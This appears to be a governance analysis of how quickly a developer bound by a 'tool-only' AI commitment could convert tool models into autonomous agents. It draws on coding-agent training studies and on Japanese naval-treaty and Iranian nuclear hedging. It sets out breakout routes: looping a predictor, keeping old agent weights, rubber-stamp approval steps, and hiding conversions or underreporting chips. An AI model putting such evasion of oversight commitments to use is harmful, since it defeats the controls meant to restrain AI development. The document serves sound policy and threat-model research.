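Here Q is the predictor's estimate of a probability, G means the user's goal is achieved, S means the safety goal is achieved, and h is the record of everything that has happened so far. do(*a*) means someone carries out action *a*. After each action, the scaffold adds the result to h and queries the predictor again.

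Almost everything that makes this an agent is outside the predictor. The goal is in the question, the memory is in h, and the choice is in the instruction to take the highest value. The predictor supplies only intelligence, and its weights don't change. If the owner deleted S, the agent would have no safety goal.

The formula omits the step of proposing actions. The predictor only scores actions that something else has proposed, and most real tasks have too many possible actions to list. Bengio and colleagues discuss the same problem for scientific experiments, and they propose training a separate generator to suggest promising ones. A converter would need something similar for actions, but an ordinary language model might be enough.

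The design also includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor a second time to estimate whether an answer would cause harm and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. The guardrail could stop a customer from building an agent, but not the owner, who can switch it off.

LawZero's safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), separates the predictor from the agent more explicitly. It puts any agency the system needs into scaffold code that people can audit, and the predictor checks what that code proposes to do. Training must never reward the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer, which rules out reinforcement learning towards future outcomes. Post-training the predictor on multi-step tasks would therefore break a condition of the safety case, but closing a loop around it would not.

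The central result is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of randomly initialised predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. According to the safety case, R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. In one illustration, a predictor safeguards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, as the safety case acknowledges.

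Even if the bound is as small as Bengio and colleagues hope, it does not address an owner who deliberately turns the predictor into an agent. The bound concerns false answers from the predictor, and such an owner needs only true ones. They state that their guarantee excludes human misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor, and they leave safety cases for such scaffolds to future work.

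LawZero has begun that work. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety case, describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees, which would involve some modified training. Such an agent might well be safer than today's agents. LawZero has not promised to build only tools, so the research breaks no commitment. But a developer that had made that promise could do similar research, call it safety work and finish with a tested design for an agent.

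The Scientist AI described here is a design that nobody has built at the scale of the leading models. Doing so would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview. The conversion is simple in theory partly because the paper assumes a very good predictor.

### Hard cases at the boundary

A model that classifies chess moves as good or bad, and has never played a game, can become part of a chess player without any change to its weights. Someone can write a short program that lists the legal moves, uses the model to rate each one and plays the move with the highest rating.

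Bengio and colleagues would look at how the developer trained the model. If it learned only to match labels in a fixed dataset, its training never rewarded it for steering a game, which is a good reason to worry less about hidden goals. But "good" in chess means likely to lead to a win, so the labels already contained a goal. A tool-only rule based only on the model could not distinguish the classifier from the player, so the rule would have to cover the whole program, including what happens to the model's outputs.

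A fixed pipeline for repairing code takes a bug report, finds the relevant file, prompts a model for a repair, runs the tests and retries up to five times. No person takes part, but the developer has set the order of the steps. Liu calls this a workflow, as opposed to a system in which the developer sets only the conditions and the model's output determines the sequence. The pipeline does one bounded task, so it is reasonable to call it a tool.

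The developer could then let the model name the next file to open, and later the next command to run, until little of the fixed order was left. Liu notes that many products already place a freely acting part inside a fixed outer sequence. The original version also has a gap, because running the tests means running code the model has just written. On the scale that Mitchell and colleagues use, writing and running new code belongs at the top, however rigid the steps around it. The pipeline stays a tool only while the test machine is closed off, because with internet access a "repair" could do almost anything a program can do.

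A tool can become an agent in practice, with no change to its model, code or settings, when a careful reviewer gets bored. For example, an employee who must approve every action might click "yes" all day without reading. This satisfies a rule that requires an approval step, but not one that requires people to choose the actions. The timing of the clicks would be some evidence that the employee isn't reading, since 600 approvals an hour leave six seconds for each. The number of refusals would be weaker evidence, because a low number might only mean that the proposals were good.

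The most important case in 2026 is a developer that already has an agent when it promises to build only tools. It stops selling the agent but keeps the weights, and puts them in a chat product that answers one question at a time. The developer has a fair argument for this, since the model gives good answers and a promise to *build* only tools doesn't cover models built earlier. But the post-training is already done, so to get its agent back, the developer only has to run the model in a loop again and give it the same permissions as before.

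Such a developer resembles a state that has made the parts of a nuclear bomb but not assembled them, which Levite and Dalton place beyond the threshold. Deleting the weights would help less if the developer kept the agent's run records, because it could train a new model to imitate them. A commitment that begins after agents are in wide use would therefore need rules for old weights and records, or its most experienced members would start with the shortest conversion times.

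### How the parts differ from uranium

Uranium is scarce, heavy and easy to count, and each bomb needs its own supply, so if a state diverts some, an inspector may find that it is missing. Model weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing. If a laboratory copies them to a second data centre, the original stays where it was, and an inspector checking the inventory would find nothing missing.

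Running a model does not use it up, so the same weights can serve customers and run a thousand agents at once if there are enough chips. The number of agents is therefore limited by compute rather than by a stock of material that gets used up, like the uranium a state needs to make bombs.

Compute is the part most like nuclear equipment. Chips, like centrifuges, are physical objects with civilian uses, and having more of them speeds up the work. But chips don't need to be rearranged as centrifuge cascades do, since those that serve a chatbot can run an agent as soon as someone loads different software. The change is also easy to reverse. A laboratory could restore the approval step before an inspection and remove it afterwards without losing any work, whereas diluting weapon-grade uranium wastes the work of enriching it.

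AI also has no equivalent of the separative work unit. Nobody can calculate from a model's question-answering scores how much post-training would make it a reliable agent, so estimates have to come from cases in which developers have turned a model into one.

No part in the table reveals an intent to build an autonomous agent as clearly as a large stock of near-weapon-grade uranium reveals an intent to build a bomb. The closest is probably post-training on long, varied tasks with no person involved, but a developer could say, perhaps correctly, that this training improves its coding assistant.

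The last difference is that an agent can help build its successor, whereas a bomb cannot enrich uranium for the next bomb. The agent can write software, build environments and run training experiments, which make up much of the work. According to Liu, OpenAI has described a million-line internal software system that its coding agents largely built. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked companies not to let untrusted AI systems design their successors, because the systems might be deceptive. A party in the middle of a breakout might accept that risk to save time, using a mediocre first agent to speed up the rest of the conversion. The time to the first working agent may therefore be a poor guide to how soon a much stronger one would follow. However, permitted coding tools would already have done some of this work under human approval, and the more they had done, the less a first agent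 would add.

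## How long it takes to turn a tool model into an agent

In published experiments, research teams have trained medium-sized language models to work as coding agents. The training took from two hours to about six days and used examples or environments that already existed. These experiments don't show that anyone could make a reliable general-purpose agent that fast, and there are good reasons to expect it to take longer.

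Closing the loop and widening permissions are mostly changes to software, so the conversion time depends mainly on post-training. Researchers measure training in GPU-hours, or hours of work by one AI chip. Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of chips gives the elapsed time, if all the chips stay busy.

Most of the scores below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people selected from SWE-bench. A system receives a problem report and a copy of the project's code, and it solves the problem if its change to the code passes tests it cannot see.

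### From a fixed workflow to an agent

The closest thing to a natural experiment is Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, first trained it for a fixed workflow, much like the code-repair pipeline in the previous section. Each step in the workflow is one question with one answer. The model names the files that need changing and writes a repair. Separately, it writes a test that should fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

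Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one repair and one test per problem. With 40 of each, the software ran every repair against every usable test and kept the repair with the best results, which raised the score to 60.4%.

Yang and colleagues then adapted the model to SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold in which the model chooses its own actions for up to 100 turns and decides when to stop. They fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a small set of examples. The examples were 5,016 trajectories (complete records of an agent's outputs, actions and results) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent on artificial bugs, and were already public. The adapted model solved 48.6% of the problems on the first attempt. Fine-tuning runs of this kind took from several minutes to two hours.

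A rough calculation suggests how many chips that would need. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the trajectories contain about 400 million tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 400 million ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 operations

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One pass through the trajectories would then take about 120 GPU-hours, or a little under two hours on 64 chips. Many companies and universities could afford this.

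The training before reinforcement learning was far larger. The team further trained an ordinary base model on about 150 billion tokens of code changes, which by the same calculation would take about 45,000 GPU-hours, or a month on the same 64 chips. If a laboratory did this work openly to build a repair tool, it would have only the two-hour step left to turn that tool into an agent.

However, the long preparation included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work, in which a model opened files, searched them, made edits and ended the session itself, without running any code. The team repeated this material four times, so it made up roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion tokens. A strict tool-only rule might well forbid this material.

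The simulated work can't explain most of the result, because the original base model, which had skipped that preparation, also became a moderately good coding agent when the team fine-tuned it on the trajectories. Over three runs of the 500 problems, the adapted base model succeeded in 578 attempts (about 39%) and the adapted Kimi-Dev in 718 (about 48%). The preparation mainly improved the final score and reduced the number of examples needed. Kimi-Dev needed only 100 trajectories to match the base model's best score, which took all 5,016.

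Without fine-tuning, the finished Kimi-Dev did worse in the scaffold than an earlier version that had not yet had reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had tied the model too closely to the format of its fixed workflow. After fine-tuning on a small number of trajectories, the finished model did better than the earlier one.

One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, shows what the conversion added. In a new release, some objects had an attribute they should not have had because a parent class lacked one line. Kimi-Dev never picked the right file in 40 runs of the fixed workflow. The adapted agents all wrote a short script to reproduce the fault, and running it again after their first repair showed that the repair had failed. Only the agent made from the finished Kimi-Dev then checked every parent class and found the faulty one.

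*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence that non-agentic training carries over to agentic tasks. It compares two sets of fine-tuning data for a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model. With agent trajectories alone, the model solved 48.9% of SWE-bench Verified problems at the first attempt and 62.8% when it had four attempts at each. With added examples of finding faults, repairing code and writing tests outside an agent loop, the figures were 49.9% and 65.2%.

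The gain is small, and extra data of any kind might have produced part of it. The model also learned from both kinds of example together, rather than being trained as a tool and converted later. But the result is consistent with Kimi-Dev's, and Nvidia acted on it, using 389,000 non-agentic examples and 125,000 agentic ones in its final data for software engineering. About three-quarters of the examples that trained this coding agent could therefore have come from a business that sold only tools.

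### Copying an existing agent

Kimi-Dev learned to act from records of another company's agent. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) made such copying much cheaper. They started with Qwen 3-32B, an open model that already solved 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent, and used a stronger open model, GLM-4.6, as its teacher.

The teacher model starts from a random function in a software project, with a vague instruction to fix some kind of bug. It makes a change and describes it in writing. The teacher then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone, and a program counts how many lines of the original change reappear in the new one. The student model trains on the teacher's trajectories.

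Shen and colleagues expected trajectories with more matching lines to be better training material, but found no difference with up to 7,400 examples. Students learned about as much from second attempts that reproduced none of the original change. The researchers suggest that even a wrong repair shows how to search a project and turn an intention into an edit, though they think correctness may matter more for stronger models. If they are right, a party that can copy an agent can get started with software projects and a teacher, without environments that have automatic scoring.

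The first examples also have the largest effect. With a slightly weaker teacher, 400 trajectories raised the score from 24.4% to 33.5% for about $75, and 16,000 raised it to 46.6% for about $3,000. With GLM-4.6 as the teacher, the score reached 49.5%.

Qwen 3-32B was already a weak agent. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model closer to a tool, which solved fewer than 10% of the problems. They collected trajectories from two teacher models, removed the failures and the tasks that were too easy or too hard, and kept about 12,600. Fine-tuning the model to copy these trajectories produced almost all of the improvement, raising the score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%.

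A model trained to copy an agent seldom becomes much better than that agent. Shen and colleagues expect that developers at the frontier, who have no stronger model to copy, may have to rely on reinforcement learning. A developer behind the leaders could copy one of their agents, or use old public trajectories if the leaders had stopped running agents. But a leading laboratory that had kept a commitment to build only tools might have no agent to copy that was as capable as its own model. The model could learn the basic habits from old trajectories, but it would have to learn by trial and error how to use the rest of its ability.

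### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning used to be the compute-intensive way to turn a model into an agent. Shen and colleagues report that two coding agents from 2025, DeepSWE and SkyRL-Agent, took 9,180 and 4,601 H100 GPU-hours to train. Both started from Qwen 3-32B.

More recently, Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on 512 repair tasks in the SWE-agent scaffold (*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, preprint, November 2026). Training took 80 steps, and in each step the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each. Every run used one machine with eight chips.

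| System | Starting model | Score before | Score after | GPU-hours | Time on the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERA | Qwen 3-32B | 24.4% | About 42% | 960, including making the data | 30 hours on 32 chips |
| SkyRL-Agent | Qwen 3-32B | 24.4% | 39.4% | 4,601 | 3 days on 64 chips |
| DeepSWE | Qwen 3-32B | 24.4% | 42.2% | 9,180 | 6 days on 64 chips |
| SWE-Gym study (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 57.2% | 62.6% | 168–401 | 21–50 hours on 8 chips |

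Only the last row gives the cluster size a team reported for the run itself. SERA's row gives the compute that Shen and colleagues say is needed to match DeepSWE's score, and 32 chips is the size of their whole cluster. For the two older systems, 64 chips is the minimum that Shen and colleagues say such projects need. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses 397 of the 500 problems and a different kind of chip.

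The two days of training in the last row improved an existing agent, since Qwen3.5-9B already solved 57.2% of the problems as an agent beforehand. That starting score is higher than the 48.6% that a model eight times larger reached in 2025 after its conversion from a workflow. Qwen's developers called the 2026 release a step towards "native multimodal agents". If ordinary models now come with agent training, many parties that sign a tool-only commitment would have little conversion left to do.

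### Why code repair is a favourable case

Software projects come with tests, so a computer can score thousands of attempts without human help. Public websites hold millions of past bug fixes that a model can learn from. An attempt usually takes minutes or hours, and a failed one does no harm inside a sealed container. Few other kinds of work have all these advantages. A lab training an agent to run a business or manage a long scientific project would find it harder to collect examples and to decide which attempts had succeeded.

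Even within computing, the skill doesn't transfer fully. The finished Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.1% of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers a wider range of command-line work. The model's training had included 490,000 examples of terminal tasks. A Qwen model of similar size solved 40.5% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that their model needs stronger agentic reinforcement learning. SERA's developers noticed a smaller problem when they used their agent in Claude Code instead of the scaffold it had trained in. After finishing an edit, it tried to call a "submit" tool that Claude Code did not have.

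SWE-bench Verified is also an imperfect measure. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of tasks that models often failed, which found that most had tests that reject valid repairs. Such tests make agents look worse than they are. Other tests accept faulty repairs and make agents look better than they are. When another team wrote stricter tests, they rejected a fifth of the repairs that had passed the original ones. Neither kind of error is likely to account for a rise from under 10% to 57.8%, but a difference of two or three points between systems means little.

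The most important gap is that none of these teams started with a model whose developer had kept agent material out of its training. Song's team came closest, but its model had still learned from ordinary coding data and instructions. A true tool-only model might be slower to convert because its training would have included no tool calls or long records of work. But it might also be much stronger than these small models, and stronger models may need fewer examples. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

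### Building and checking environments

The runs in the table could take only days because someone had already built the environments. Shen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning for coding agents requires months of engineering to build sealed environments where a model can run code, and that recent projects averaged a dozen or more authors. Anyone starting without environments would have to do this work first.

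For code, a tool company could borrow much of what it needs. Song and colleagues used about 13,000 ready-made containers from four public collections, each holding a software project and its tests. Moonshot automated part of the work of building containers for Kimi-Dev. Its software set the programming language version, installed what each project needed and checked that the tests worked. This succeeded for 3,846 of about 6,380 tasks, or 60%. A tool company could do the same openly.

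A working environment may still give the wrong reward. Zhang and colleagues examined SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 repair tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejected correct repairs. In one task, the test required the exact wording of a warning that the problem report never mentioned. A model that fixed the fault therefore received no reward unless it also guessed that wording.

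These errors affected the results. Training on the original tasks added 3 points on SWE-bench Verified but nothing on SWE-bench Pro, a second benchmark that includes other programming languages. Training on the same number of checked tasks added 5.4 points on Verified and 2.4 on Pro. On a smaller set of practice problems, the model trained on the original tasks reached its best score after 30 steps and then got worse.

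The main audit ran from 13 to 15 October 2026 and cost at least $1.30 per task in AI model fees. That speed depended on two frontier models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which worked partly as autonomous agents for up to 90 minutes at a time. A party that had kept a tool-only promise could not have used such agents in advance, so it would have to check its tasks more slowly with human approval or wait until the breakout had begun.

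### Frontier models and long tasks

A frontier developer would also have more training to do than an academic team. Kimi-Dev's agent fine-tuning used about 0.3% as many tokens as the preparation before it, but that fine-tuning was short and covered only one skill. Nemotron-Cascade 2 went through seven more stages after its fine-tuning, including separate rounds for following instructions, human preferences, long documents and software engineering. One stage had about 180 steps. Yang, Liu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning much more broadly than they had with their previous model. They also found that training in one field could damage skills in another, so they added a stage to recover the lost skills.

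How much this would lengthen a breakout depends on the share of compute that goes into reinforcement learning. If a model's main training took 90 days, agent training on the same chips would take nine days if it needed a tenth as much compute, and another 90 days if it needed the same amount. The trend towards more reinforcement learning therefore makes a breakout within days less likely for the strongest agents, unless the developer has already done most of that training for its tools.

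More chips cannot shorten reinforcement learning indefinitely. In the standard method, the model makes a batch of attempts, the software updates the model, and only then can the next batch begin. Each step lasts at least as long as its slowest attempt:

training time ≥ number of steps × length of the slowest attempt

In the SWE-Gym study, 80 steps took 21 to 50 hours, or about 16 to 38 minutes each. If each attempt had lasted a full day, 80 steps would have taken at least 80 days, however many chips the team had. Developers can get around this by scoring parts of a task or using attempts from a slightly older version of the model. They may also find that skill on short tasks extends to longer ones. The adapted Kimi-Dev kept solving more problems when it was allowed more than 70 turns, while the adapted base model levelled off at around 50. But 70 turns of code repair is far less than weeks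 of unsupervised work.

Reliability is a further problem. An agent that succeeds at 62.6% of its tasks has about a 10% chance of completing five in a row, if failures are independent. For a 90% chance of completing ten in a row, it would need a success rate of about 99%. Song and colleagues found that success rates fell as attempts grew longer. This is partly because hard tasks take more turns, but the researchers also blame errors and irrelevant material that build up over a long attempt.

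Testing for that level of reliability takes time too. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 300 trials without a failure. It could run these in parallel, so a round of day-long trials might take only a day. But after each serious failure, it would have to change the model or the scaffold and start the round again. Ten rounds would take at least ten days, plus time for repairs.

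A party in a hurry might not need such a reliable agent. When good results are easy to recognise, it can run many copies of the agent and keep the best result. The adapted Kimi-Dev solved 48.6% of problems on the first attempt and 74.0% at least once in ten attempts. SWE-Master's score rose from 61.4% to 70.8% when a language model chose the most promising of eight attempts without running any of the code. Extra chips can make up for some missing reliability in software work, and probably in automated AI research. They would help much less where a single mistake does serious damage or can't be undone.

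### Conversion times for four starting points

The time needed depends on what the party already has and how good an agent it wants. "Days" is a cautious estimate for a developer that has kept the weights of an old agent, since it has nothing to train. It is also a fair estimate for a coding agent like those in these studies, if the environments or trajectories are ready. The invented laboratory in the opening section has a strong model and a stock of workspaces, so it could probably have a useful coding agent within days. It would more likely need weeks or months to build a reliable general agent.

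In the table, "measured" means that a team reported the time, and "calculated" means that the time follows from reported GPU-hours and an assumed number of chips. All the estimates in the last column are inferred from the range of 9 to 90 days for reinforcement learning, the time needed for testing, and the months of engineering that environments can require. These estimates could be far off, especially if permitted AI tools speed up the engineering.

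| Starting point | Coding agent like those in the studies | Reliable general agent at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Retained agent weights | Minutes to hours (inferred) | Hours to days, if the old agent was reliable |
| Tool model with ready environments | Up to 2 hours with ready trajectories (measured, Kimi-Dev); 3 to 6 days by reinforcement learning on 64 chips (calculated, from models with some agent ability) | Weeks to months |
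| Tool model without environments | About 30 hours on 32 chips if there is an agent to copy (calculated, SERA, from a model with some agent ability); otherwise weeks to months (inferred) | Several months |
| Base model only | Up to 2 hours with ready trajectories, for a weaker agent (measured, Kimi-Dev's base model); about a month on 64 chips for Kimi-Dev's full preparation (inferred from its token count) | Several months, and probably longer than for a finished tool model |

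## Whether a party that can convert in days still needs to hide anything

If a developer could turn its tools into a working agent within days, it isn't obvious why it would bother with secrecy. The argument that it needn't goes like this:

1. A tool-only commitment permits every part of an autonomous agent.
2. The developer can join the parts faster than others can detect the joining and respond.
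3. Owning the parts does not prove an intention to join them.
4. The finished agent gives its owner an advantage that later discovery cannot undo.
5. Hiding therefore adds cost and brings little benefit.

The conclusion rests on a comparison. Hiding is worthwhile only if

(p(open) − p(hidden)) × V > K

Here p(open) is the chance that others stop a developer that gathers the parts in public, and p(hidden) is the same chance for one that gathers them in secret. V is what the agent is worth to the developer, and K is the cost of secrecy. K is large, if only because a secret data centre has no customers to pay for its chips. If the first four claims are right, p(open) is close to zero and secrecy can hardly reduce it. If p(open) were 5% and p(hidden) were 3%, secrecy would be worth at most 2% of V. Secrecy might even raise the risk of being stopped, because a hidden site looks more suspicious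 than a public one. But if p(open) were 40%, secrecy could be worth more than a third of V.

Japan between the world wars and Iran more recently both did much of their hedging in public, and their cases offer some evidence about how safe that is.

### The rules may tighten

Rules that permit every part today may not last. A developer that openly stockpiles chips and training workspaces gives its rivals a reason to tighten the rules or to gather the same parts themselves.

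Something like this happened with aircraft carriers. In the Washington treaty of 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets. The treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of carriers, against 135,000 each for the United States and Britain, according to a U.S. Navy history. It counted only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, and in 1929 Japan began building a smaller one, the *Ryujo*. The London treaty of 1930, formally the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, closed this gap by defining carriers to include any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", that was purely for carrying aircraft.

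The London treaty still set no limit on slow, lightly armed auxiliaries, such as the tenders that supply submarines. An exempt auxiliary could have a design speed of at most 20 knots and carry at most four guns above 3 inches and three aircraft. It could not have fittings for landing aircraft. Governments had to notify each other of most new warships, but not of these auxiliaries.

In 1933 Japan laid down the *Taigei*, a submarine tender designed from the outset for possible conversion to an aircraft carrier. *Submarine Tenders* (1943), a US Division of Naval Intelligence sheet, lists the ship with a top speed of 20 knots, four 5-inch guns and three aircraft, the most the exemption allowed on each count.

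The negotiators had anticipated conversion, and the Washington treaty forbade peacetime preparations for arming merchant ships, apart from stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The conditions for naval auxiliaries were narrower, and a hull capable of taking a flight deck later could meet them all.

The rules did tighten, but it took eight years, and Japan could continue its preparations with ships the new rules exempted. Governments might revise an AI agreement faster, but each revision would also hurt companies that use the same parts for ordinary tools, and those companies would resist it. Rivals could match a developer's stockpile without changing any rule, so the developer has some reason to understate how much it has.

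### Untested conversions take longer

The Japanese navy expected to convert the *Taigei* in three months, but the work took more than 11, from 20 December 1941 to 30 November 1942. An American bomb hit the ship in the yard on 18 April, when the work was already four weeks late. The diesel engines gave only half the expected power, so the yard replaced them with destroyer-type turbines. Many hull welds were weak. *The End of the 'Bokubokan' in WW II* (MacDonald, 1963), a history in the US Navy's aviation magazine, calls the results of Japan's quick conversions "discouraging".

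Other conversions took almost as long. According to Haze Gray's *Auxiliary Seaplane Carriers*, Japan built the seaplane carriers *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* for easy conversion into oilers, submarine tenders or light carriers. The dates for the *Chitose* below come from a warship blog's *Japanese seaplaner tender 1934-1943 and aircraft carrier Chitose 1943-1944* (2011). Published dates for when the tender *Tsurugisaki* became a carrier differ by a few weeks, and the later date is from Rikukaigun, a reference site on Japan's armed forces.

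| Original ship | Name as a carrier | Work began | Work ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Taigei* | *Ryuho* | 20 December 1941 | 30 November 1942 | 11 months (3 planned) |
| *Tsurugisaki* | *Shoho* | Early 1941 | 30 November or 22 December 1941 | Under a year |
| *Chitose* | *Chitose* | 26 January 1943 | Commissioned 1 November 1943, completed 1 January 1944 | 9 to 11 months |

Even a finished carrier needed aircraft and trained pilots. The *Shoho* had room for 30 aircraft but carried only 18, four of them obsolete fighters, into its first battle in May 1942, where American planes sank it. Japan later fitted short flight decks to two battleships, but MacDonald notes that it had no aircraft left for them by the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944, so they fought there only as battleships.

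A failed software conversion wastes hours or days rather than months in a dockyard, but repeated failures can still take weeks. Suppose each attempt takes five days and has a one-in-four chance of producing an agent good enough to justify breaking the promise. If the attempts are independent, the developer should expect to need 5 ÷ 0.25 = 20 days. For a 90% chance of success, it would have to allow eight attempts, or 40 days (1 − 0.75^8 ≈ 0.90). If it had found and fixed the faults in a rehearsal, the first attempt might well succeed, but rehearsing means running an autonomous agent, which the developer has promised not to do.

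Much of the rehearsal happens lawfully. Customers who use a tool that asks for approval at each step test its model and scaffold every day. They don't test how the system behaves when nobody corrects it for hours, which is when long tasks often go wrong. A developer that ran agents before making its promise has already tested this, so the temptation to rehearse in secret is strongest for a developer that has only ever built tools.

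The conversion would have to stay secret while it was under way. In wartime, Japan kept conversions secret for much longer than a few days. In June 1943, more than six months after the *Taigei* had rejoined the fleet as the carrier *Ryuho*, the American sheet still listed a submarine tender that "may be converted". Analysts did detect some conversions. Two Division of Naval Intelligence sheets from that August, *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (1943) and *Escort Aircraft Carriers* (1943), mention reports of converted tenders, passenger ships and oilers, and correctly identify the carrier *Zuiho* as a former tender. But in 1945 the US Pacific Fleet's *Japanese Naval Shipbuilding* still listed the *Ryuho*, *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* only as ships "believed to have been converted".

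American analysts had recognised that the *Taigei* could become a carrier but missed the conversion when it happened. A peacetime laboratory is much less closed than a wartime dockyard, and its employees can resign and talk. But the laboratory would have to keep them quiet for days rather than months.

### What gives away an intention

A hull that could take a flight deck proves little about what its owner intends. A written requirement proves a good deal more.

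After the London treaty capped Japan's fleet of cruisers armed with 8-inch guns, the navy designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in triple turrets. According to Navypedia, a naval reference site, the naval staff required that shipyards be able to replace these quickly with twin 8-inch turrets. Anyone who read that requirement would have known that the navy meant to fit the larger guns later, but foreign observers could see only a large cruiser with lawful guns.

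The treaty obliged Japan to report each cruiser's largest gun and its standard displacement, which is its weight without fuel. Japan reported the guns truthfully but declared a displacement of 8,500 tons when the 1931 design had already reached 9,500. On trials the *Mogami* displaced 11,169 tons, although a trial weight normally includes fuel. In 1935 the Royal Navy's head of ship construction remarked that the Japanese must be building ships "out of cardboard or lying". Japan began fitting the 8-inch guns in 1939, after the treaty had lapsed. By October 1942, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) listed an official displacement of 8,500 tons and an estimate of 14,000.

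Japan probably understated the weight because the treaty capped its total cruiser tonnage, so it could use each unreported ton on another ship. A tool-only commitment that capped a developer's chips would similarly tempt the developer to underreport them. The claim that nobody needs to hide purchases therefore holds only if there is no limit on quantity.

Iran hid more than Japan did, including some things it could have declared. Its safeguards agreement allowed enrichment and at first did not require it to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But Iran had secretly imported uranium from China in 1991 and used some to test centrifuges in Tehran, and it should have reported both. In August 2002 an opposition group exposed the large enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. Iran then put Natanz under inspection and installed thousands of centrifuges there. It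 kept a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, secret until September 2009, when it told the IAEA about the plant a few days before American, British and French leaders made it public.

Iran also concealed work that had no good civilian explanation. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device. Some of the work continued after 2003, but the agency found no credible sign of any after 2009 and judged that it had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. Iran denies that it ever sought a weapon. In 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive on the programme from a warehouse in Tehran. The records had been kept for many years after the work ended, and they were much harder to explain as civilian than a centrifuge.

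Iran said that it had built Fordow as a protected site in case of military attack. The fear was reasonable, as the United States bombed both Fordow and Natanz in June 2025. The claim that owning the parts proves nothing therefore has a weakness. Proof of intent matters to inspectors and courts, but a government can act on suspicion alone. A developer that openly accumulates the parts may face sanctions or sabotage even if nobody can show that it meant to break its promise.

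Still, work on a warhead is hard to explain away, whereas a design for a safe autonomous agent may be exactly what its developer says it is. Evidence of a decision to convert, such as a timetable or a message explaining why an approval step must be easy to remove, would be more damaging to the developer. A developer that had not decided to convert would have no such documents, but without a plan its conversion would be slower and less certain.

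### How much discovery can still undo

Once a developer has trained an agent, others can never be sure that it has deleted every copy. They may still be able to take away much of the benefit. Suppose that the agent makes the developer's research *s* times as fast, and that rivals take *t* days to discover this and do the same. Then:

lead gained = (s − 1) × t

A party whose agent speeds up research by half gains 30 days of progress from a 60-day head start. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A party seven months behind would need about seven more months to catch up if its agent doubled the speed of its research, and just over three weeks if its agent made research ten times as fast. These figures assume a constant speed-up. If each agent helped to build a faster one, the lead would grow more quickly.

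The advantage is therefore hard to undo only if the agent is extremely good at research. Such an agent would presumably be a reliable general agent, which takes weeks or months to build, rather than a coding agent, which takes days. This weakens the claim that a fast conversion gives a lasting advantage, because the fastest conversions are likely to produce the least decisive agents. The exception is a developer that already had a very strong agent when it made its promise and kept the weights.

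Discovery can also hurt a developer after it has finished its agent. Finke assumes that signatories have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, and argues that their main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations. Reputation matters more if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with the rest. A developer that depended on foreign customers or imported chips would still have something to lose, so it might keep the finished agent secret too, contrary to the assumption that secrecy no longer matters by that stage.

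### Leaving in the open

A party can avoid most of this secrecy by withdrawing from its commitment before it converts. Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave if the state itself decides that extraordinary events, related to the subject of the treaty, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events.

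In December 1934, Japan gave notice under the Washington treaty, which required two years' notice but no reason. The naval limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Work on converting the *Taigei* began almost five years later, so the conversion broke no treaty. Rikukaigun lists the *Tsurugisaki* as a 29-knot tender, nine knots above the limit for exempt auxiliaries. Japan launched the hull in 1935 but completed the ship in 1939, when the limit no longer applied. Japan needed to hide its plans and the true size of its cruisers while the treaties were in force, but by the time it carried out the conversions, it was hiding them only from its enemies.

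Leaving the Washington treaty had a drawback for Japan, because one country's notice ended the limits for everyone, including the United States, whose shipyards could build far more than Japan's.

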